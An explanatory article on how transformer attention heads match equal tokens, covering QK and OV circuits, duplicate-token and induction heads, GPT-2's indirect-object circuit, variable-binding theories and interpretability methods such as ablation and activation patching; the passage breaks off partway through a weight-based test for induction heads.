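# Induction heads and variable binding: how transformers match equal tokens

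## What attention computes, and what matching and binding mean

Transformer language models often continue a text by finding an earlier place in it that matches the current one and copying what is there or next to it. For example, if an invented surname has appeared once after a first name, the model can supply the surname when the first name appears again. Researchers have traced part of this ability to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The best known of these are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Related circuits perform variable binding, which means recalling which value belongs to which name. Both depend on testing whether two things are the same. A transformer has no built-in equality test, so it has to learn one as a product of vectors.

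### Tokens, the residual stream and the attention head

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A higher logit means that entry is more likely to be the next token.

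*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing itself. Layers read from it by linear projection and write to it by addition, so different components can use different subspaces of the same vector without interfering with one another. The stream has room for many such subspaces because it has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often uses 64 or 128. For example, the vector at the word "sat" can hold the identity of "sat" in one subspace and the identity of the preceding word, "cat", in another.

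An attention head turns the residual vector xᵢ at the current position into a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ. For each position j up to and including the current one it also forms a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, and a value, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. Training sets the matrices, which then stay the same for every input. The attention score is the product of query and key, scaled by the square root of the key's dimension d:

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

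A softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, j′), summed over all available positions j′

The head then adds W_O Σⱼ a(i, j) vⱼ to the residual stream at position i.

The softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. If one position in a hundred matches and the other 99 score zero, a score of 4 gives the matching position about 36% of the weight, while a score of 8 gives it about 97%. A matching score that is high enough in a short text can therefore be too low in a long one. Position enters the calculation separately. Some models add a position vector to the embedding, and others use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions.

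### Where a head attends and what it carries

Elhage and colleagues rewrote these formulas to combine the four matrices into two. (They leave out the division by √d, which one can fold into the weights.) The score depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, since qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ. This product, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. What the head writes after attending to position j depends on W_O and W_V only through the product W_OV = W_O W_V, called the OV circuit. The separation is exact in that one can record a head's attention weights, hold them constant, and study the head's output as a linear function of its input.

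What an attention head carries depends on the token it attends to, not the token it attends from, and this can cause errors. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to an earlier "keep", and then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". This helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but the head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the weights of one-layer models.

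With more layers, heads can build on one another. A head in the first attention layer can compare only what the embeddings and the position scheme provide. A later head reads vectors to which earlier heads have already added something, and the addition can reach it by three routes:

- In K-composition it enters the later head's key and changes what that head can find at a position.
- In Q-composition it enters the query and changes what the head searches for.
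- In V-composition it enters the value and changes what the head carries away.

V-composition only chains movements of information. For example, two heads that each copy from the preceding position, applied in sequence, bring information from two positions back. Composition through keys or queries changes the attention pattern itself, and no single head can reproduce the result. Elhage and colleagues studied small models without MLP layers and found induction heads only in those with at least two attention layers. Their explanation is that the comparison needs a key into which an earlier head has already written the preceding token.

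### Equality matches

An equality match is a high attention score caused by the query side and the key side carrying the same content. The content may be a token, a position index, an arbitrary tag, or a feature, meaning a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a recognisable property. For tokens, multiplying the embeddings into the QK circuit gives a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. If a head matches equal tokens, the table's large entries are on the diagonal.

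Such a table can have billions of cells, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a weighted group of tokens raises attention towards that same group. Elhage and colleagues also use eigenvalues for the related problem of detecting heads that copy, but warn that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some individual tokens less likely to be copied. They therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence but not proof.

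The same content need not be the same vector. When the current token is "cat" and the key at "sat" contains a record of the preceding "cat", the two sides encode the word in different subspaces. The relevant part of the score, before scaling, is then

e(cat)ᵀ W_QK W′_OV e(cat)

where e(cat) is the embedding and W′_OV belongs to the earlier head that made the record. The equality test lies in the whole product, and someone who inspected W_QK against the bare embeddings would miss it.

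A high score at the right position doesn't establish that an equality match produced it, because a score is a sum of many terms. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits the attention scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In one prompt, the text introduces an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Part of the score came from "Mary" features in the query pairing with "token after Mary" features in the key, which is an equality match on a word. Another part came from features for the name of an aunt or uncle on both sides, which is a match on a category. A third part came from a general bias towards names, which involves no match. The method explains the scores but only partly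 explains the softmax competition between positions, since a head may attend to one position because something lowered the score of another.

### Variable binding

Variable binding means linking a value to a name or role that can be used to recall it. The link has to be temporary, and the same procedure should work for any content, whether "x = 7" or "x = 3".

Researchers disputed whether neural networks can bind variables long before transformers existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network which represents a thought as a set of active features cannot record which features belong together. If the features are of the kind John-as-agent, Mary-as-patient and loves, then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A separate feature for every combination would distinguish the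 two, but the number of features would approach the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a Turing machine and so handle structured symbols, but said it would then merely be the hardware of a classical architecture. Smolensky began the work in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) as a response. He binds a filler vector f to a role vector r by multiplying every component of one by every component of the other, written f ⊗ r, and adds the bindings together. The string "aba" becomes a ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂ + a ⊗ r₃, and if the role vectors are linearly independent, each filler can be recovered exactly. The drawback is that a binding needs as many units as the product of the two vectors' dimensions.

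A classical computer binds variables to values using addressable memory. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, describe variables as addresses that point to the locations of their values, which keeps the machinery separate from the values it handles. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the induction circuit to this kind of memory. One head stores the preceding token, whatever it is, in a dedicated subspace, and a head in a later layer retrieves it. They call this "somewhat analogous" to indirect addressing, in which an instruction specifies a memory location that holds the address of the needed item. The analogy is only partial because a computer's address picks out one cell, whereas attention compares a query with every available key and returns a weighted mixture of values.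 The "address" in a transformer is also stored content that some component had to write.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, goes further and reads attention as an approximate vector-symbolic architecture. Such architectures represent symbols by nearly orthogonal high-dimensional vectors, bind pairs of them with an operation such as elementwise multiplication, and store several bindings by addition. On this reading the keys are stored roles, the values are fillers, and a query is a role cue that retrieves the filler bound to it. The link to Smolensky's construction is exact if one drops the softmax and the scaling, because

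Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

which is a sum of bindings applied to a cue. With the softmax in place the resemblance is looser. Dhayalkar expects it to hold best when keys are nearly orthogonal and attention is concentrated on few positions, and to fail when one head serves several functions or spreads its attention widely. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, so it offers a vocabulary more than a finding about any particular model. The vocabulary also leaves out a step. The key and the value at one position both come from the same residual vector, so a head can retrieve "Oslo" through "Ben" only if something has already placed a trace of Ben where Oslo stands, or a matching mark on both.

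### Three questions for any circuit

A description of a matching circuit therefore has to specify what content the head compares, which component wrote that content, and what the head retrieves when it finds a match.

When a word repeats, as in "The cat saw another cat", an attention head at the second "cat" can attend to the first by comparing their token identities. Both identities come from the embedding, so this doesn't require an earlier head. The head may retrieve the word itself or a signal that the word has occurred before.

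In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the likely continuation is "sat". A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at the position of "sat" that the token before it was "cat". An induction head then compares the current token, "cat", with that record. They match, so the head copies the identity of "sat" from that position and raises its logit.

The third prompt is "Anna lives in Rome. Ben lives in Oslo. The city where Ben lives is". The model should fetch "Oslo", but the other two answers are no longer obvious. An earlier head may have copied "Ben" to the position of "Oslo", so that the model compares names. The model may instead match the second person with the second city by their order, or it may have attached a shared tag, called a binding ID, to Ben and Oslo. All three mechanisms produce the same output on this prompt, and telling them apart requires intervening on the model's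 internal state.

### Ablation and interchange interventions

In an ablation, researchers remove or overwrite a component's output to see what the model can no longer do. Kamath and colleagues ablated part of a key. Their prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". They chose the heads most responsible for carrying "Sally" forward, roughly 3–10% of all heads. In those heads, they removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally" and left the values unchanged. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". Because the values were intact, the result shows that those heads needed the features to find "Sally" on this prompt.

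Ablation can understate or overstate a component's role. Kamath and colleagues could produce the same effect by ablating fewer than half as many heads if they froze the attention patterns of all the others. They suspect that when one head stops attending, later heads begin to attend in its place, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component was unused. Millière and Buckner explain how ablation can overstate a component's role. Networks spread their representations over many units, and a single unit often takes part in several representations, so removing it can impair a behaviour by disturbing something else that the behaviour relied on.

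An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from a run on another input. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model first runs on "The capital of France is", and its activations are stored. It then runs on "The capital of Germany is", with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the output moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the country that the model uses in its answer. Patching is more specific than ablation because the expected result is a particular new answer, not just a worse one.

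What the swap can reveal depends on how the two inputs differ. The France and Germany prompts both ask for a capital, so swapping between them can't show where the model represents that request. Even a successful swap doesn't show whether other components carry the same information, or whether the replaced activation changed where a later head attended or only the information it read there. The choice of inputs matters especially for binding. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs with lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and asked it for the value of z. In their main intervention, they changed the 8 to another digit and looked for activations that, when swapped in, made the model answer with the new digit. This traces the value's path through the network. But both programs use the same variable names, so the swap doesn't change any comparison between names. Showing how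 the model matched one name with another requires a second pair of inputs in which the names differ.

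## Detecting that a token has occurred before

The simplest equality match, between a repeated token and its earlier copy, takes a single attention head, called a duplicate-token head.

### The query-key matrix

If we ignore position, the attention score between a current token a and an earlier token b is e(a)ᵀ W_QK e(b) / √d. In a duplicate-token head, this score must be large when a and b are the same token and small otherwise.

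A head can detect that a token has occurred before by using the same matrix P for its queries and keys. The attention score between tokens a and b is then the dot product of P e(a) and P e(b), divided by √d, where e(a) and e(b) are the tokens' embeddings. The dot product is positive when the tokens are equal, because it is the squared length of P e(a), and near zero when the two vectors point in unrelated directions.

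The head can also attend to the current position, whose token always matches itself. If there is one earlier copy, a head that compared only tokens would split its attention about equally between that copy and the current position. To favour the earlier copy, the head also needs a positional term that lowers the current position's score. The self-match is still useful when a token has no earlier copy, because the softmax weights must add up to one and the head therefore has to attend to something.

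### How large the margin has to be

Suppose that one position out of n matches and that its score exceeds the score of each other position by a margin D. The softmax gives the match a weight of

w = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

Solving for the margin gives

D = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

To give the match a weight of 0.9 among 1,000 positions, a head needs a margin D of about 9.1, the sum of the two terms, 6.9 and 2.2. The required margin is 6.8 for 100 positions and 13.7 for 100,000. It grows by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, but if a head's margin stays at 9.1, the weight on the match falls from 90% among 1,000 positions to about 8% among 100,000. If the token has several earlier copies, they share the weight.

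### Telling 50,000 tokens apart in 64 dimensions

OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but the queries and keys of each head have only 64 dimensions. At most 64 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that space. However, the vectors only have to be nearly perpendicular, and many more than 64 vectors can meet that requirement.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) shows this with random signatures. Each item gets a list of d random values, each +1 or −1. The dot product of a signature with itself is exactly d, while its dot product with another signature is a sum of d random signs, typically about √d in size. With 64 dimensions, a match therefore scores 64 and a typical mismatch about ±8. Large mismatch scores become exponentially rarer as d grows, so the number of dimensions needs to grow only logarithmically with the number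 of items.

Among 50,000 random signatures of length 64, each still has on average about two others that score at least half as high as a true match. Such a pair causes trouble only when both tokens occur in the same text. The many ordinary mismatches have a more regular effect, because the softmax exponentiates the scores and a mismatch above zero therefore adds more weight than one equally far below zero removes. In the example with 1,000 positions, this noise raises the matching score needed for a weight of 0.9 from 9.1 to about 9.9.

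Adler's calculation gets harder when the embeddings overlap, as they must when a model has more tokens than residual dimensions. The head then has to identify each token from a vector that partly resembles many others, and the noise increases with the number of tokens the head handles. For m tokens and a residual stream of d_model dimensions, a single head of Adler's design needs on the order of (m/d_model)² log m key dimensions. Several heads that divide the tokens need only about (m/d_model) log m in total. A proof for softmax attention adds another logarithmic factor. When Adler trained single attention layers on the problem, the smallest total number of key dimensions that worked was close to 1.19 (m/d_model) log m.

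These figures are for arbitrary pairings, where the weights have to store which token matches which. Matching equal tokens takes much less storage because the query and the key start from the same embedding. Projecting both with one random matrix preserves the match without storing anything about individual tokens. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude, and projecting them down to 64 dimensions adds noise of about 0.13. The head's narrow width therefore matters more than the overlap between embeddings. Real embeddings of related words, such as "cat" and "cats", tend to lie closer together than random vectors, so a head may partly confuse them.

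An informal experiment tested for effects of limited capacity in a two-layer attention-only model with 256 residual dimensions and 32 dimensions per head. The model read random sequences that contained a token A followed by B and ended with A again. The experimenter compared the log-odds of B after the final A with its log-odds when everything before that A was shuffled. The earlier pair made B more likely for nearly every token, but by very different amounts. Tokens with unembedding vectors similar to B's also became more likely, ending up about halfway between B and random tokens.

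The rise in the logits of tokens similar to B is weak evidence of lossy storage, because anything that raises B's logit also raises the logits of tokens with similar unembedding vectors. The variation between tokens is more informative. Matching can work with an imprecise record of A, but the output has to single out B, so a simple compression account predicts more variation across choices of B than across choices of A. The experiment found about the same amount for both. Some tokens evidently match and copy better than others, but how the model compresses them remains unclear.

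### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes the best-known circuit that uses duplicate-token heads, which is in GPT-2 small. The task is to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and a plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56.

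Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of interchange intervention that replaces a head's output only along its direct route to one chosen component. The replacements came from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They identified 26 heads, of which the following do most of the work (3.0 means layer 3, head 0, counting from zero):

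- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write a signal about its position. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 provide a similar signal by a different route.
- At the final "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and carry the signal forward. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.
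- Also at "to", name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 receive the signal in their queries. It steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise her logit.

The name movers copy almost any name. When Wang and colleagues passed the vector at a name through the OV circuit of one of these heads, the same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was less than 20%. So the choice between the names must come from where the heads attend. After path patching removed the input from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

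Wang and colleagues then asked whether the S-inhibition heads transmit the name to avoid or its position. They replaced these heads' output with output from altered sentences, in which the name, the position or both pointed to the wrong person. A misleading name reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. A misleading position reduced it to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John", and with both misleading it fell to −3.16. Changing the position therefore had more than twice the effect of changing the name.

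The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads with a false position caused at least 88% of the drop that Wang and colleagues got by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in a different repeated name at the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. The signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions, since lengthening the opening without changing this distance had no effect. Detecting the repetition therefore produces a pointer to the earlier copy. The weaker signal about the name presumably comes from the second "John" itself, which the S-inhibition heads attend to.

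Removing the duplicate-token heads lowers the logit difference considerably. The 26 heads alone, with the outputs of all other heads replaced by their averages, reach a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Without heads 0.1, 3.0 and 0.10 (the last of which has a less clear-cut duplicate pattern), the figure drops to 0.60. Restoring only head 0.1 raises it to 1.90.

The evidence that these heads test for equality is less direct. On sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy. Because the tokens were random, grammar and meaning can't explain this. Every copy was exactly 100 positions back, so this test alone can't rule out a preference for that distance, but the heads also match names in the sentences, which are other distances apart. Wang and colleagues didn't have time to multiply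 the token embeddings into the QK circuit to see whether it acts as a "collision detector", or to check whether the OV circuit copies position vectors.

The list of heads is also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also searched for sets of heads that would expose further gaps, and found some for which the effects of removal on the full model and on the isolated circuit differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

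Indirect object identification doesn't require a duplicate detector. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on six-token sequences with six possible names. A one-layer model with a single head could not choose between the two names in a sequence, but one with two heads was always right. One head's output was closest to the sum of the two names' vectors, and the other's was closest to the correct name minus the wrong one, so adding them cancels the wrong name. A duplicate-token head could not have contributed, because in a one-layer model nothing written at the second mention can reach the final position. These models were trained only on one fixed format, so the result is weak evidence about how GPT-2 solves the task, but it shows that correct answers alone are not evidence that a model detects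 duplicates.

### Duplicate-token neurons

A later analysis of GPT-2 small's first layer describes three heads that attend to identical tokens. Head 0.1 attends more to nearby copies, and head 0.10 gives about a quarter of its attention to copies. Head 0.5 spreads its attention almost evenly over all copies, except with very common tokens, such as full stops and "and", which it seems to treat as a group.

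GPT-2 adds a position vector p(i) to each token embedding. If a token t occurs at positions i₁ to iₙ and the head gives these positions the weights wⱼ, which add up to one, the mixture that enters its OV circuit is approximately proportional to

e(t) + Σⱼ wⱼ p(iⱼ)

The first term is the current token's own embedding, which the residual stream already contains, so only the positions of the copies are new. If a word occurs at positions 200 and 500, head 0.5 adds an equal mixture of the two position vectors at position 500. If the word occurs only at position 500, the only position vector the head adds there is that of 500.

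Some neurons in the first MLP layer can detect how far back a token's earlier copies are. Head 0.5's positional contribution to neuron 1168 falls almost linearly as the attended position increases, so an earlier copy contributes more than the current position does. The other heads in the layer mostly attend to recent tokens or to the text as a whole. Their contributions offset the downward slope, which would otherwise make the neuron respond to position itself. The net input therefore grows with the average distance to the copies. Copies that lie 100 tokens back on average add about 1.0, roughly what the neuron needs to activate, so it responds to words that recur about once a paragraph and seldom to words that appear in every sentence.

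The calculation treats the model's normalisation steps as linear and covers one neuron in detail. It does not show whether later layers use the neuron's output. The neuron also cannot explain the indirect-object circuit, because the two mentions of a name in that task's sentences are far too close together.

### The duplicate signal in another task

A signal that a token is repeated doesn't determine what the model should do about it. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the indirect-object circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They then gave the model a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of the pencil.

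In the colour task, as in the name task, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repetition, in this case at the second "pencil". Later heads use this signal to avoid the repeated item in the name task and to find the right part of the list in the colour task. Heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 collect the information about the question at the final position, and mover heads then copy a colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the collecting heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads.

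GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. After Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, so the mover heads respond to inhibition in the same way in both tasks. The researchers chose what the heads should suppress, so the gain doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself.

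### When both names are repeated

Wang and colleagues summarised the circuit as an algorithm: find all the names, remove the repeated ones and output the one that is left. If both names are repeated, no name is left to output. They tested this case by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to 1.23, though the model wrongly preferred "John" in only 23% of cases. An extra mention of John in the same place did not reduce performance, so the repetition of "Mary" matters.

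In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested sentences with extra mentions of "Mary". One extra mention reduced the full model's logit difference from 3.48 to 2.12, and two reduced it to 1.23. The isolated circuit scored higher, at 2.72 and 3.17, although its algorithm should have failed completely. The researchers traced this to their method of isolating the circuit. Overwriting everything outside it had cut the connections from the extra "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads, so these heads could detect only the repetition of "John". After the researchers restored those connections, the circuit scored below the full model, as it had on the original sentences. The repaired circuit contained the same 26 heads.

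In the full model, heads 3.0 and 8.6 treat the two repeated names about equally, but S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mainly to the second "John". The model does better when "Mary" comes first in the opening clause. Nainani and colleagues suspect that head 2.2, a previous-token head that favours whichever name appeared first, is the cause. They did not work out how the S-inhibition heads select the right repetition.

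An experiment from August 2026 separates detection from suppression more clearly. Its prompts repeat a name inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and each is paired with a prompt that replaces the extra "Mary" with a neutral word such as "Cedar". Over 128 pairs, the repetition lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads did attend from the "Mary" in the place name to the earlier one, with an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57, but the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John".

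The drop is much smaller than in the earlier tests, where the extra "Mary" was the subject of its own sentence. A plausible explanation is that the S-inhibition heads respond mainly to repeated names in a particular grammatical role. The experiment can't confirm this, because it measured attention without intervening on it and the effect varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.84). But it is evidence against the simple version of the algorithm, because detecting a repeated name was not enough to suppress it.

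Other information helps the model find the right name. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. The method splits the input to a head's attention score into contributions from earlier components, then removes the most influential ones until the head no longer attends to a given position. The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to which name came first, while those in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, grouped by the wording of the sentence.

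Name-mover head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses it to find the name. When the indirect object comes first, that feature does not help, and the head relies on more general signs of sentence structure. The model therefore finds the answer partly from the name's place in the sentence, not only by ruling out the repeated name. A language model wrote the descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether the description fitted. The labels are therefore tentative, but the division into two groups does not depend on them.

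## The induction circuit: match the current token, copy what followed it

A duplicate-token head finds an earlier copy of the current token. To continue a repeated sequence, a model also has to fetch the token that came after that copy. It usually does this with two attention heads in different layers, a previous-token head and an induction head, which together form the induction circuit. The name refers to the inductive inference that if B followed A earlier in a text, B is likely to follow A again.

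### The circuit on the sequence 7 2 9 7

Suppose a model receives the tokens 7 2 9 7 and has to predict the next one. A 2 came after the earlier 7, so the circuit should predict 2.

The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there into a separate subspace of the residual stream. The vector at position 2 then contains both the token 2 and a record that 7 came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, makes its query from the current token, 7, and its keys from these records. Only the record at position 2 matches. If the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, the attention weights are as follows:

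| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on position 2 is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4, or about 0.98. The current position also holds a 7, but its key encodes the 9 before it. An induction head therefore avoids the duplicate-token head's problem of matching the current token with itself.

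The OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, not the record stored beside it. If it adds 10 to the logit of a token that receives all the attention, the logit of 2 rises by about 9.8, the logit of 9 by 0.07, and the logit of 7, which occupies two positions, by 0.13. With the same weights, the model would continue 4 8 1 4 with 8, as long as the weights match 4 with 4 as well as they match 7 with 7.

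The example leaves out two complications. At position 1, the previous-token head has no earlier token to attend to, but its attention weights must add up to one, so it would attend to the 7 itself and wrongly record that a 7 came before it. If the last token were 3 instead of 7, nothing would match, so the induction head would spread its attention evenly and copy a mixture of all the tokens.

A special token at the start of the text solves both problems. It gives position 1 a predecessor and the induction head somewhere to attend when it finds no match. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads attend to the start token in such cases. The value vector there is small, so the head then adds almost nothing. If the start token always scored 2.5 in the example, it would get about 75% of the attention weight without a match and 7% with one.

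### Why the match is shifted by one position

A head that compared 7 directly with 7 would attend to position 1, copy the token there and predict another 7. A better OV circuit wouldn't help, because in these models the vector at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at position 1 can't contain the 2. The head has to attend to position 2 or later. But the embedding at position 2 is the same whether the token before it is 7 or 5, so unless an earlier head has recorded the previous token there, nothing in the content of that position connects it with 7.

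Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by building the shift into the model. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key of the position before:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, the key at a position describes the preceding token, so one head can do what otherwise takes two. Ordinary one-layer models, which lack induction heads, improve much less than deeper models at predicting tokens late in a text. With smeared keys, one-layer models also showed the larger improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training. This suggests that the shifted key is the only thing here for which one-layer models normally need a second layer.

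### Finding the copy first, then moving one position on

A model can also shift the query instead of the key. On 7 2 9 7, a duplicate-token head attends from the last 7 to the first one and copies the vector for position 1. The induction head turns this vector into the one for position 2 and uses it as a query, so it attends to the 2. Olsson and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic and report evidence of it in GPT-2. This circuit uses Q-composition, whereas the previous-token circuit uses K-composition.

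If the position vectors consist of sines and cosines, a single matrix can move a pointer from any position to the next, because adding one to the position rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle. GPT-2 learns its position vectors, so a matrix may only approximate the step. This doesn't work in models that keep position vectors out of the residual stream, such as models with rotary embeddings and those Olsson and colleagues trained, which add position information only when they compute queries and keys.

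The two routes should behave differently when a token has several earlier copies. With a previous-token head, the position after each copy fully records the token before it, so each gets the full matching score and the softmax then divides the attention among them. With pointer arithmetic, the duplicate-token head averages the position vectors of the copies before the comparison. If there are four equally weighted copies, each following position matches about a quarter of the query and gets about a quarter of the score. Repetition would therefore lower the matching scores, unless the duplicate-token head favoured one copy.

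The earlier finding that duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small write a signal about position fits the pointer route, which needs such a signal, but it doesn't show which route a given induction head uses. Testing that would require changing the record of the preceding token and the copied position separately to see which change moves the head's attention.

### Prefix-matching and copying scores

Tracing the weights is much harder in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

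*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* computes the prefix-matching score on a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones. The sequence appears four times in a row after a start token. The score measures how much attention goes from each token to the matching places in earlier repeats, averaged over ten such inputs. The start token matters because some heads that match prefixes in ordinary text score unusually low without it.

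The paper's appendix describes the attended token as the one before the earlier copy, which contradicts the paper's account of the mechanism. The LessWrong forum post *some common confusion about induction heads* instead describes prefix matching as attention to the earlier copy itself. Under that definition, duplicate-token heads would score high. Anyone comparing published scores therefore has to check which position the researchers counted.

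*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by comparing each head's attention pattern with that of an ideal induction head. A perfect match scores 1.

The copying score uses 25 random tokens without repeats. Researchers multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on each logit, subtract the average effect and set negative values to zero. They then calculate the attended token's share of the remaining increase across all the tokens in the sample, and rescale that share to between −1 and 1.

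A head can do well on one score and poorly on the other. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.75 for matching and 0.89 for copying, and mostly repeated text literally. Another head, which also took part in translation, scored 0.85 for matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process this head's output further, and the copying score does not measure such indirect effects.

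Many later studies use only the matching score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B, using 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98. A high copying score doesn't single out induction heads, because nearly all heads seem to copy to some extent. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed heads in order, starting with those that copied least, and found that the model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the start. Still, the matching score measures only where a head attends, so a head chosen by it alone may not copy the tokens it attends to.

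The score seems to identify heads that match many kinds of content. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) measured it in SpiritLM, a model that reads both text and speech tokens. The pattern of high scores across heads was similar for random text, random speech and a mixture of the two, although the size of the scores varied.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) added a penalty for prefix matching to the training objective. At two of the penalty strengths tested, the scores fell but the models still learned to repeat random sequences. In one of these models, a head read the necessary information one position away from the usual place. In 7 2 9 7, for example, a head could attend to the 9, because the previous-token head has stored a copy of the 2 there. The head would need a key that identifies the 9 as two positions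 after a 7. This head would score low, even though the model finds the right answer by a closely related method.

### Testing for the match in the weights

The weights provide a test that doesn't depend on any particular input. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, W_QK the induction head's QK circuit and W′_OV the OV circuit of the previous-token head. The product

M = Eᵀ W_QK W′_OV E

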